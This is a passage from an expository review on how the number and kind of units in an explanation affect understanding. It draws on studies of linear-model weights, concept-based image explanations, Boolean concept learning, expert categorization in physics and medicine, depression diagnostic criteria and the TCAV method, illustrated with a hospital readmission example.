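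Some of the sparse chart's disadvantage may instead come from inaccuracies in the simpler model it shows. Abdul and colleagues treat the what-if score as a measure of how well the user's understanding matches the predictor or the truth. If they scored all three groups against the same standard, people who read the sparse chart correctly still lost points whenever its model was inaccurate.

The full chart, which had the most visual chunks, did worst when people had to rely on memory and best when they could look at it. A patient who gets one consultation might therefore need fewer units than a nurse who has the chart on her screen. Brian Lim, one of the researchers, says in NUS Computing's article *Human-centred explainable AI* that applying an explanation to new cases "reflects a deeper level of understanding" than remembering it. If he is right, the full chart did best on the more important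 test.

People rated their mental effort at about 5.8 out of 7, with no significant difference between the charts, even though the reading times differed. (The paper contradicts itself about which chart they found easiest to understand.) Perceived effort can evidently differ from measured effort, so studies that rely on ratings should be read with caution. For example, *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether visual properties such as the number of turning points are related to the mental load people report. A designer can learn from this which curves look difficult, but not whether people misread them.

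### Two weights or eight

The best-known comparison of a short and a long explanation is a set of four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked them to predict the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. The short version of the model used two features:

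price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The long version used these same three numbers and added weights for six more features, including distance to the subway and days on the market. In the first experiment, for each version, one group saw the model's weights and another saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ten ordinary test apartments for which the two versions gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000.

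In the simulation task, people who saw two weights guessed the model's prediction most accurately. With two weights, many people can work out in their heads that the model's price for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet is $1,015,000. People who saw eight weights did worst, with larger average errors than people who saw none. They could have ignored six of the eight features and still reached the right rounded price, but they had no way of knowing that. Everyone had studied ten examples beforehand, and people without weights seem to have guessed better from their impression of those examples than people with eight weights did from an unfinished calculation.

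The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the eight-weight result, although the result appeared again in the second experiment with 750 new people. The statistical test also compared the eight-weight group with the other three groups combined, including the very accurate two-weight group. The evidence that eight weights are worse than none is therefore weaker than the evidence that two are better than eight.

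Better simulation did not lead to better decisions. People who saw a two-feature model with its weights followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model whose weights were hidden. Both groups would have done better on ordinary apartments if they had accepted the model's predictions.

Seeing the weights even made some errors harder to catch. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1,516,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, attribute the problem to information overload, as the original paper does.

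If the cause is overload, two units are enough to produce it. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and people who saw its two weights were again worse at correcting the price. A message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms largely removed the difference. So did the third experiment's procedure, in which people made their own estimates before they saw the model. Both changes draw attention to the apartment itself, so the problem may be where people look more than how much they have to read. That would be a reason for the nurse to estimate a patient's risk before opening the explanation, even if it has only two lines.

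### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

More units don't necessarily hurt if a computer adds them up. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of an image classifier that names the scene in a photograph. Each explanation was a weighted sum of visible things. For example, a bed might count for "bedroom" and a coffee table against it.

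The researchers divided 125 people into groups that saw 8, 16 or 32 of these concepts, or no concepts and ten example images for each scene. People in the concept groups ticked every concept they could find in a photograph, and the computer immediately calculated a score for each of four scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
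|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Median seconds per photograph | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |
| Concepts present that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct scene | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row shows how often people's ticks gave the correct scene the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which perfect ticks would give the right answer. The errors in this row therefore came from missed or wrongly ticked concepts, not from arithmetic.

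People missed more concepts as the list grew, but the scores matched the correct scene about as often with long lists as with short ones. A plausible reason is that missing one of thirty-two concepts changes the total less than missing one of eight. People who saw thirty-two concepts spent nearly thirty more seconds per photograph without getting a more accurate result.

The example images allow a rare direct comparison between prototypes and weights. People took less time with ten images for each scene than with eight concepts, and were only slightly less accurate. But the people who saw images didn't have to tick anything, and a photograph of a bedroom is much quicker to take in than a patient's record. So we can't infer much from this comparison about whether the nurse would find five past patients' records easy to use.

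Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts and describe 32 as an upper bound. Their performance data don't show a limit there, since nobody had to use more than 32. The bound comes mainly from a second part of the study, where people saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model and picked the length they preferred. Of these people, 33 percent chose 16 concepts, 28 percent chose 8, 21 percent chose 32, and only 6 percent chose 64. One practical sign of strain at 32 was that the researchers gave people in that group five photographs instead of ten because the full set had become "too long and overwhelming".

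All these results are several years old and come from small models (regressions for house prices and a modest image classifier). People's ability to add eight numbers has probably not changed since 2018, but how much of a model's behaviour a designer can express in eight numbers may have. None of these experiments tested that for the larger models now in use.

### The same units under different rules

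How hard two units are to handle depends on the logic that connects them. The hospital might flag patients who have both heart failure and kidney disease, or patients who have exactly one of the two. Both rules use two units, but when they are written with only "and", "or" and "not", each condition appears once in the first rule and twice in the second: (heart failure and not kidney disease) or (kidney disease and not heart failure).

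Jacob Feldman argued that this difference predicts how hard a category is to learn. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000), he measured a rule's complexity by counting the features in the shortest formula that expresses it, including repeats. When people learned categories from examples, the categories with longer formulas were harder to learn.

Feldman's measure also offered an explanation for a much older result. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories of objects with three yes-or-no features. There are eight possible objects, and every category containing exactly four of them belongs to one of six types. Two categories are of the same type if swapping features or reversing their values turns one into the other. The table shows the six types as rules for flagging patients, where H is heart failure, K is kidney disease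 and D is diabetes.

| Type | Patients the rule flags | Formula | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Those with heart failure | H | 1 |
| II | Those with exactly one of H and K | (H and not K) or (K and not H) | 4 |
| III | Diabetics with heart failure, and others with kidney disease | (D and H) or (not D and K) | 4 |
| IV | Those with at least two of the three | (H and (K or D)) or (K and D) | 5 |
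| V | Those with H and at least one other, or with none of the three | (H and (K or D)) or (not H and not K and not D) | 6 |
| VI | Those with one or all three | (H and ((K and D) or (not K and not D))) or (not H and ((K and not D) or (D and not K))) | 10 |

Shepard and his colleagues found that people learned type I most easily, then type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and roughly equal, and type VI was the hardest. Feldman had calculated a length of six for each of the three middle types, which matched this order. Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that types III and IV have shorter formulas, as the table shows. With the shorter formula, type III ties with type II, although people found it harder. So formula length separates the easiest type from the hardest, but it doesn't fully explain the order in between.

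The length also depends on which operations the formula may use. If "exactly one of" counted as a basic operation like "and", type II would have a length of two. Type VI would shrink from ten to three, because applying "exactly one of" first to H and K, and then to the result and D, flags the same patients. People still find type VI very hard, which suggests that they don't have this operation ready to use. Similarly, a designer can shorten a written rule by coining a name, such as "transition burden", without making the pattern easier to see.

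Participants in these experiments had to discover a rule from examples, while the nurse normally gets the rule in writing. Even type VI is easy to apply once stated, because she only has to count the conditions and check whether the number is odd. Formula length is therefore more useful as a warning that a rule may be hard to learn from prototypes. If the hospital showed her eight past patients without the rule, she would probably see "heart failure" at once but might never find "an odd number of conditions".

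### Adding up and one-way effects

The hospital could write type IV as a points system, with one point for each condition and a flag at two points. Type I is the only other rule in the table that could be written as a points system. Type IV is also monotone, meaning that an additional condition can never remove a flag. Under type II, by contrast, kidney disease adds a flag for one patient and removes one for another.

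Even so, people in the 1961 experiments learned type II faster than type IV, possibly because type II involves only two of the three conditions. But in 1981, Douglas Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel compared categories that a points system can separate with ones it can't, and found no general advantage for the first kind. The direction of an effect matters more when people learn how one quantity depends on another. Berndt Brehmer's experiments in the 1970s suggested that people first try a rising straight line, then a falling one, and only later a curve.

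Additive and monotone models have a clearer advantage when the reader can see the explanation. In an additive model, changing a feature from a to b changes the sum by f(b) − f(a), whatever the values of the other features. A nurse can therefore answer a what-if question about one feature by looking at one unit, even if there are forty on the screen. If kidney disease adds 5 points alone but 12 with heart failure, she has to look at both units. If the model is monotone, she can tell which way the score will move without arithmetic.

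This advantage shrinks if the contributions add up on one scale and the screen shows another. Many additive risk models add logarithms of odds. In such a model, a condition that doubles the odds raises a 12 percent risk to 21 percent and a 50 percent risk to 67 percent. The nurse therefore needs the patient's starting risk as well as the unit to answer a question about percentages.

A simulation task doesn't benefit in the same way, since the reader has to combine every unit to get the whole prediction. People with eight weights struggled with this task. Negative weights can add to the difficulty. One of Abdul and colleagues' participants was confused that "increasing" could mean an increase in the negative direction. The eight-feature apartment model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms because it already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately, but that weight looks like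 a mistake when read alone.

Readers also differ in how they combine units. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, identified seven reasoning strategies among people who used rules and weights to predict a decision or to work out what would change it. For example, one nurse might add up every weight, while another looks only at the largest two. The second nurse would hardly notice whether the list had five lines or ten, so the effort each unit adds may differ between readers, even for the same chart and task.

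### Setting a limit

A numerical limit is easiest to defend when it applies to one kind of unit, one task and one group of readers. If nurses had to calculate the readmission score by hand, the hospital could test versions with two, four, six and eight weights and stop where errors began to rise. The published experiments don't establish that number. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only two and eight weights, and their participants were members of the public. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, studied 271 prospective physicians, who are more like the hospital's staff, but measuring how explanations affect mental load isn't enough by itself to determine how many lines to print.

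How many units are useful can depend on the task. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to decide which of two models was more accurate, and the researchers varied how many of the top features were shown. Someone making that comparison may never add up the features' contributions, while an auditor looking for a single suspicious code needs the whole list. Miller's limit of seven and Cowan's limit of four can't determine how many units either reader should see, because both limits concern material that is no longer in view.

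A limit on units also doesn't show how much an explanation loses by meeting it. When Abdul and colleagues simplified additive models for four datasets, the loss of accuracy varied a lot. On some datasets, a hybrid was as accurate as the full model and nearly as easy to read as the sparse one. On others, every reduction in cognitive load reduced accuracy. A rule of "at most five units" could therefore be harmless for one hospital's model but ruin the explanation of another's. Designers can also technically satisfy such a rule by merging heart failure and kidney disease into one line, which lowers the count but hides more information.

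The hospital could instead limit only what the nurse sees first. The screen might show five conditions and a sixth line, "all other codes: 2 points", so that the total stays correct and she can see how much the short list omits. She could open any line to see its codes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's weights until the user asks for them, though they did not test this. Most readers would not have to read the long list, but a nurse who trusts the five lines will seldom open the sixth, so she would usually miss large scores that nearly cancel, such as 30 and −28.

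## Experts' concepts and diagnostic categories as units

Two people can divide the same material into the same number of units but have few units in common. A cardiologist, a ward nurse and a billing clerk might each divide one patient's record differently, because their training affects which codes they group together and how much detail they want about each group. A hospital that limits an explanation to five lines therefore still has to decide whose units those lines should use.

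### Sorting physics problems

Some of the best-known evidence comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just completed a semester of mechanics. Participants sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first.

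Experts and novices sorted the physics problems into about the same number of groups, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, and both made nearly the same groups when they sorted the cards again. But they grouped different problems together. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on inclined planes. The experts grouped problems that looked nothing alike, such as two that a physicist would solve using conservation of energy. Experts and novices shared only five of the 20 categories that Chi and colleagues list.

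Chi and colleagues call the objects and terms in a problem its surface structure, and the physical law that governs the solution its deep structure. The experts took longer than the novices on their first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, probably because they had to work out which law applied. Experts don't always recognize their units immediately from the raw features, so an explanation that supplies the unit could save even them some work.

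A second study used 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared under different laws. One novice sorted them by object, while a professor sorted all but one by the law the researchers had in mind. The novice also labeled one group "Conservation of Energy". It contained two problems that mention energy but that a physicist would solve using conservation of momentum. Anyone who saw only the label would have thought he was sorting like an expert.

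In the third study, two experts and two novices had three minutes to say everything they knew about a label such as "inclined plane". One novice described the angle of the slope, the block and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert started with the laws that might apply and the conditions for using each, then covered much the same physical details as the novice. The label made her think of a method. The label "Kidney disease 5 points" may similarly remind a kidney specialist what to check next, while a patient learns from it only which organ is involved.

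Finally, two physicists and two novices said which features of a problem had led them to their approach. The novices named things mentioned in the problem's text, such as friction and gravity. The physicists named features they had inferred, such as "no external forces" or a "before and after situation". The only feature both groups named was "spring". Chi and colleagues call the inferred features second-order features, which are good examples of derived concepts.

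Experts and novices may start from the same words in a problem. When eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how difficult a problem was, their choices overlapped heavily, and the experts' words were nearly always a subset of the novices'. If clinicians are similar, a hospital trying to discover a cardiologist's units has to ask her what she concludes from the codes, as well as which codes are important.

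These later studies involved very few people, often one or two at each level. The first study, the strongest of the four, had sixteen participants.

### Students who sort like experts

*Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (Mason and Singh, 2016) repeated the sorting task with 403 students in three courses. Mason and Singh could recover only seven of the original 24 problems, so they wrote the other 18 of their 25 themselves. The table shows the share of each group that used each of several categories. The third column covers only the seven original problems, which were given to one of the two classes that studied physics without calculus.

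| Category | Novices, 1981 (8 people) | Experts, 1981 (8 people) | Algebra-based class, original problems (109 people) | Calculus-based class, new problems (180 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | none | 19% | 18% |
| Pulleys | 37.5% | none | 16% | 2% |
| Newton's second law | none | 75% | 18% | 38% |
| Energy principles | none | 75% | 31% | 73% |
| Momentum principles | 25% | 75% | 11% | 64% |

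None of the eight novices in the 1981 study had a category for energy principles, but nearly three quarters of the calculus-based class did. Mason and Singh conclude that it's wrong to call all introductory students novices. They suggest that the 1981 volunteers may have forgotten the material because they weren't taking the course, but this seems a weak explanation, since those volunteers had only just finished it. A sample of eight could easily have been unusual, although Mason and Singh doubt that this accounts for the whole difference.

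The percentages include everyone who used a category, whether or not they used it correctly. Some of the students who wrote "energy" may have grouped problems that merely mention energy, as the novice in 1981 did. The students also didn't share a single set of beginner's categories. In the class that received the original problems, each student made about seven groups, but the researchers needed 59 categories to cover everyone's.

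For the hospital, a job title is therefore a poor guide to the units a reader has. One ward nurse may have spent ten years in cardiology, while another may have arrived from orthopaedics last month. A sorting task would be a cheap way to find out which units staff have. The hospital could print its codes on cards, ask staff to group the codes they would act on in the same way, and use the most common groups as candidate lines. It would also learn which codes staff leave out of "heart failure".

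Experts don't always agree on how to group problems. In the last of the 1981 studies, one physicist separated "work" problems, in which some energy dissipates, from problems where energy is conserved. The other treated work problems as a special case of conservation. Both groupings lead to correct solutions, so a designer would have to choose one or let readers separate the two kinds of problem themselves.

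Surface appearances can also mislead experts. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people to judge whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on deep structure, but similar surface features clearly made their judgments worse. A specialist might therefore see a connection between two codes partly because they have similar names or appear next to each other on the screen.

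### How specific a name an expert uses

Readers can agree about which things belong together and still prefer different levels of detail. Most people who see a picture of a robin call it a bird, even if they know what a robin is. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called this middle level, between "animal" and "robin", the basic level. They suspected that experts might be different, and Tanaka and Taylor tested this in *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991) with dog experts and birdwatchers who had at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices in the other's field.

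Participants first listed the features of categories such as "animal", "bird" and "robin". A feature counted as new if the person hadn't already listed it for a more general category. Outside their own field, people gave about eight and a half new features for "dog" or "bird" and fewer than six for a particular breed or species. In their own field, they gave about eight at both levels, so the experts' extra knowledge was mostly about particular breeds or species. These figures are sums of the behaviours, body parts, sizes and colours in the researchers' table.

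The experts then named pictures as quickly as they could, using the specific name for 57 percent of the pictures in their own field and 21 percent of those outside it. In a third experiment, they saw a word followed by a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The table gives the average times for correct matches.

| Milliseconds to confirm a match | Specific name, such as "robin" or "beagle" | "Bird" or "dog" | "Animal" |
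|---|---|---|---|
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

In their own field, experts recognised the specific kind about as fast as the general one. They hadn't become slower at the general level, so expertise gave them a second convenient level in addition to the first. Tanaka and Taylor don't claim that the basic level had moved, because "dog" remains the most general level at which the animals look alike, even to an expert. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, put it more strongly, describing a "downward shift" in recognition.

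By analogy, the line "heart failure" in an explanation may be about right for a ward nurse but too general for a cardiologist, who distinguishes a heart that pumps weakly from one that doesn't fill properly. The cardiologist would want more lines than the nurse, but a designer who thinks of experts as people with bigger chunks might give the cardiologist fewer.

The bird experts used specific names for 74 percent of the birds, but the dog experts did so for only 40 percent of the dogs, so years of experience can't be the whole explanation. Tanaka and Taylor point out that birdwatching is largely identifying species, while dog experts mostly handle, train or breed one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts in their study had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures. They also suggest that expertise can be as narrow as a single category, so that someone who owns a collie calls it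 a collie but calls all other breeds dogs. Similarly, a patient who has had diabetes for twenty years could want the diabetes line split up and the other four left whole. A screen that lets him open each line separately would suit him better than a single switch between simple and expert versions.

Mental health may be an exception. Tanaka and Taylor mention a 1984 study by Murphy and Wright in which experienced clinical psychologists had less distinct categories than child counsellors or undergraduates, possibly because the categories used in psychological assessment are more abstract than kinds of birds. If experience blurs the boundaries between diagnoses, an explanation that assigns each symptom to only one diagnosis might suit undergraduates better than psychologists.

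### What physicians do with the details

Medicine appears to contradict the chess experiments, in which the strongest player remembered the most. In *How expertise develops in medicine*, Schmidt and Rikers (2007) describe a young man who arrives in an emergency room with shaking chills, a temperature of 41°C, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and puncture wounds on his arm. In their illustration, a final-year medical student explains step by step how bacteria from a dirty needle enter the blood, cause the fever and widen the arteries, while an experienced internist says only that the man has developed sepsis from contaminated needles.

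*On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes a process called knowledge encapsulation. With practice, a physician packs many detailed facts and the links between them into a few broader concepts that explain the same things. For example, sepsis accounts for a patient's chills, pulse and blood pressure together, so the physician no longer needs to think through how the bacteria behave.

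Schmidt and Boshuizen tested the idea on 120 people: 24 first-year students of allied health sciences, who stood in for laypeople; 24 medical students from each of the second, fourth and sixth years; and 24 internists. All read a 270-word description of a patient with acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves, for three and a half minutes, a minute and a quarter, or thirty seconds. They then wrote down everything they could recall, gave a diagnosis and explained the disease process. The researchers divided the case into 71 propositions, or small statements, such as one saying where the doctor heard a heart murmur.

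With three and a half minutes to read the case, all three groups of medical students recalled significantly more of it than the internists, who gave the best diagnoses. This is the intermediate effect, in which people partway through their training remember more than either beginners or experts. With only thirty seconds, the effect disappeared, and the internists and sixth-year students recalled the most. Extra time greatly improved recall in every group of students but made no significant difference to the internists.

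The internists also wrote about five times as many summaries as the sixth-year students, counting only statements that covered at least two propositions. The inference "septic condition" covered 26 of the 71 propositions. The internists' explanations of the disease were short as well. One internist used 10 propositions, while a fourth-year student used 42 and tried to account for almost every sign in the text.

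A second experiment tried to produce the effect deliberately. Participants spent either thirty seconds or three and a half minutes saying everything they knew about endocarditis, and then all read the case for thirty seconds. Intermediates again recalled the most. Schmidt and Boshuizen take this as support for their view that students remember a case through the detailed biology it brings to mind.

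The way the researchers scored recall may exaggerate the difference. An internist who writes "septic condition" seems to get credit for one proposition, while a student who lists the findings behind it can get credit for as many as 26. But scoring can't fully explain the difference. Schmidt and Rikers cite a study by Eva and colleagues that tested recognition instead of written recall, and participants at the intermediate level still recognised more of the patient's details than experts did.

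One apparent exception is useful for designers. Norman and colleagues had found that kidney specialists remembered cases made up entirely of laboratory results much better than advanced students did. It later turned out that participants in that study had commented on each result as they read. When Wimmers and colleagues had kidney specialists comment in this way, the specialists again did better, and when they let them read normally, the intermediate effect returned. (Schmidt and Rikers mention another study in which experts recalled more, and they have no explanation for it.)

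A specialist who opens "heart failure 8" and reads its nine codes will therefore probably remember the name and forget most of the codes. If the hospital wants her to check them, it should ask her to comment briefly on each one. That would take too long for every patient on a ward but would be reasonable in an audit of thirty cases.

### Taking a concept apart again

A physician who uses a diagnostic category such as "sepsis" still knows the biology behind it. In a study by Van de Wiel and colleagues, doctors, clinical clerks and advanced students explained 20 clinical concepts in terms of the underlying disease processes, and the doctors' explanations were the fullest and best. Patel and colleagues found that experts used more biomedical concepts when a case was difficult. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) describe knowledge acquired earlier as a kind of sediment that remains available when newer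 structures fail.

These findings support one part of the theory but count against another, the claim that doctors rarely use basic biology. If that were true, doctors should be slower with it than students who have just learned it, yet some studies found them faster. Schmidt and Rikers accept that they probably underestimated how much doctors use it in practice.

A physician can work out how sepsis lowers blood pressure in general, but not that this patient's pressure was 110 over 40. An explanation for specialists can therefore leave out the textbook material but should keep the patient's own values easy to find. A patient may need both the textbook material and the values.

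The theory also suggests which new groups readers could learn. In experiments by Woods and colleagues, some students learned lists of features for several diseases, and others learned the causes that connect the features. The two groups were about equally good at diagnosis at first, but a week later the students who had learned the causes did better. The eleven codes in "transition burden" only tend to occur together, so the nurse can't use a shared cause to remember them. If the designers had grouped codes that follow from one problem, such as fluid building up in the body, she might have remembered the list more easily.

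Physicians seem to encapsulate outside their own specialty too. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, found much the same pattern in cases from another field as in cases from the physician's own. But the review by Schmidt and Rikers cites work in which experts used more encapsulating concepts within their specialty than outside it. A cardiologist reading the line for lung disease probably still thinks in clinical concepts, though she may have fewer to choose from.

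### Illness scripts

As physicians see more patients, they reorganise this knowledge into illness scripts. A script is a story-like account of a disease that contains little about its mechanism and much about its enabling conditions, the circumstances that make someone likely to get it. Schmidt and Rikers give the example of a woman with a fever during an influenza epidemic. She probably has influenza, but if she has just returned from a region with malaria, the doctor has to consider malaria too, because the trip makes it plausible even though it doesn't explain the fever biologically.

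In an experiment by Hobus, general practitioners diagnosed 16 short cases, each with only one complaint and some enabling conditions. Experienced doctors were almost twice as accurate as inexperienced ones. In a second experiment without the enabling conditions, the difference disappeared. Schmidt and Rikers conclude that advanced expertise seems to depend solely on knowing enabling conditions. This conclusion is too strong, because the cases in the second experiment contained only a complaint, and even a very good doctor can't do much with that.

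Researchers also disagree about who knows the most enabling conditions. Schmidt and Rikers report that the number people mention rises with expertise and with the number of patients they have seen with the disease. But in *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise*, an interview study by Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, people at intermediate levels of expertise stood out for mentioning many of them, even as a share of everything they said.

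The hospital's explanation has no obvious place for such conditions. Its five lines are all diseases, so a code for drug use or living alone would go under "all other codes", even if the model relies on it heavily. A doctor who thinks in scripts might look for drug use next to the infection it makes more likely. That's hard to arrange because drug use makes several diseases more likely, so the designers would have to repeat its code or divide its points between lines.

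Expert concepts also group findings that more obvious categories would separate. Sepsis, for example, connects a patient's temperature, blood pressure, breathlessness and puncture wounds in the skin. An explanation organized by organ would list these findings on several different lines, and the doctor would have to connect them.

At the last stage of the theory, physicians also remember individual patients and sometimes use those memories to diagnose new ones. This supports using prototypes as units, at least for experienced readers. But a doctor remembers much more context about her own patients than a stranger's record provides, so the hospital's examples may help her much less.

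### Narrower kinds and larger bundles

The birdwatchers preferred narrower categories than novices did, while the internists preferred broader concepts than students did. These results are compatible because each concerns a different one of the two kinds of hierarchy in the 2026 theory of concepts and chunks. "Robin" is narrower than "bird" because it applies to fewer animals, and "sepsis" is broader than "fever" because it covers more of what is wrong with one patient.

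A good diagnosis can apply to few patients but account for many findings in each of them. An example is "endocarditis of the aortic valve", a concept that one internist used to explain the case.

Designers who need fewer lines usually move up the classification instead, from endocarditis to heart disease and then to circulatory disease, until everything fits on the screen. Each step tells the reader less about the patient because the broader category applies to more people. To give specialists units like their own, designers should look for a specific condition that accounts for several of the patient's codes, and use a general heading only for the remaining codes. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on explanations of a model, and it may not work for a patient whose codes have no common cause.

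### A diagnosis that covers 227 combinations

Even a specific diagnosis can cover very different patients. The American Psychiatric Association's manual lists nine symptoms of major depression. A patient needs at least five of them, and at least one of the five has to be a core symptom, either depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. (The manual has further requirements, such as how long the symptoms last.)

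Nine symptoms that may each be present or absent give 512 combinations, and 256 of those include at least five symptoms. Some of those 256 include neither of the two core symptoms.

| Symptoms present | All combinations | With neither core symptom | Combinations that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 21 | 105 |
| 6 | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| 7 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 256 | 29 | 227 |

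Two patients diagnosed with major depression may have only one symptom in common. One might have depressed mood, poor sleep, fatigue, poor appetite and trouble concentrating, while the other has loss of interest, guilt, restlessness, thoughts of death and fatigue. They share only fatigue, and their core symptoms differ (depressed mood in the first patient, loss of interest in the second). Some of the nine symptoms also cover opposites. Sleeping too little and sleeping too much both count as the sleep symptom, so even patients with the same five symptoms can differ.

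A reader also learns little about any one symptom from the name. Trouble with sleep appears in half of the 512 possible combinations and in 141 of the 227 that qualify, or 62 percent. If every combination were equally common, a nurse who learned that a patient had major depression could raise her estimate of a sleep problem only from 50 to 62 percent. The name would supply about 1.2 of the 9 bits (the measure Miller used) needed to specify which of the nine symptoms the patient has.

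Equal frequency is an unrealistic assumption, because some combinations are much more common than others among patients, and most people have none of the symptoms. The nurse therefore learns far more in practice from a diagnosis of depression than 1.2 bits suggests, mainly because it separates the patient from the healthy majority. But she still doesn't know which of the 227 combinations this patient has.

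Such variety also occurs in diagnoses other than depression. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite a study of health records by Doshi-Velez, Ge and Kohane, which examines clusters of other illnesses within autism. If people with autism fall into groups with different medical problems, a line for "developmental diseases" hides variation both between diagnoses and within one of them.

### When to open a diagnosis

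Clinicians can reasonably reply that a category doesn't have to be uniform to be useful. A nurse can hand over a patient with the single word "depression", and the next shift will know which team to call. Physicists' categories are useful in the same way. Novices expect the things in a group to look alike, but physicists group springs and falling blocks under conservation of energy because the same method works for both, even though they have little else in common.

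This reply suggests that a category serves a reader well if she would do the same thing for everyone in it. If the nurse only has to decide whether to book a follow-up call with the mental health team, she can ignore the 227 combinations, but if she has to decide whether to ask the doctor about the patient's sleep, she needs more than the name of the diagnosis.

The category used in an explanation should also make sense as a description of what the model does. If the nurse would treat all patients with heart failure alike, the two codes that lower the score matter for checking the model but not for planning care.

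Depression can fail the first test and pass the second. Billing records usually contain a code for the diagnosis and nothing about the separate symptoms. If the hospital's model receives this code, it can't distinguish a patient who sleeps badly from one who feels guilty unless another code reflects the difference. "Depression 2 points" is then completely faithful, because the clinician had already reduced the symptoms to a single code.

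The two losses need different remedies. Opening a line shows the reader the codes that designers combined in it, but not the symptoms that a clinician combined in a single code. An explanation that calls this code a raw feature describes the model correctly, but a reader could easily conclude that there is nothing more to know about the patient.

Opening a category also matters more for an unusual patient, since experts fill in missing details from their general knowledge. A computer could open a line automatically when the patient's codes differ from the usual pattern for that diagnosis, or when the codes inside the line have large effects in opposite directions. Most lines would then stay closed, and an open one would be a reason to look more closely.

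For depression, the opened line should link to the clinical notes, where the nurse may find out whether the patient is sleeping.

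## Concepts that people choose for explaining a neural network

The hospital's billing codes have names, but when a model's input is an X-ray, the raw features are thousands of pixels, and no single pixel represents a concept like "bone spur." A person has to choose that concept and then find out whether the model uses anything like it.

Most models for images are neural networks, which process an input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results, and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The pixels enter at the first layer, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer.

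A neuron is hardly a better unit for a reader than a pixel. Its activation is a number without a name, and the network may spread what a person calls "striped" over many neurons that also respond to other things. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore let a person choose the concept and looked for a combination of neurons that corresponds to it. (Been Kim, the first author, had written about cognitive chunks with Doshi-Velez earlier that year.)

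### A direction for "striped"

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras. She collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. If the layer has 500 neurons, each picture becomes a point with 500 coordinates. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

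She then takes a set of zebra pictures and calculates how fast the network's zebra score would change if each picture's activations moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations of picture x, h is the part of the network that turns them into a zebra score, and v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The dot means multiplying ∇h and v entry by entry and adding the products.

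In a made-up layer with only two neurons, let v be (0.6, 0.8).

| Zebra picture | Effect of neuron 1 on the score | Effect of neuron 2 on the score | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| D | 3 | −2 | 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the final score is 0.75. Kim and colleagues call the method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it would still be 0.75 if picture B's sensitivity were −20. If the chosen layer feeds straight into a weighted sum, every picture has the same sensitivity, so the score has to be 0 or 1 however weak the concept's influence is.

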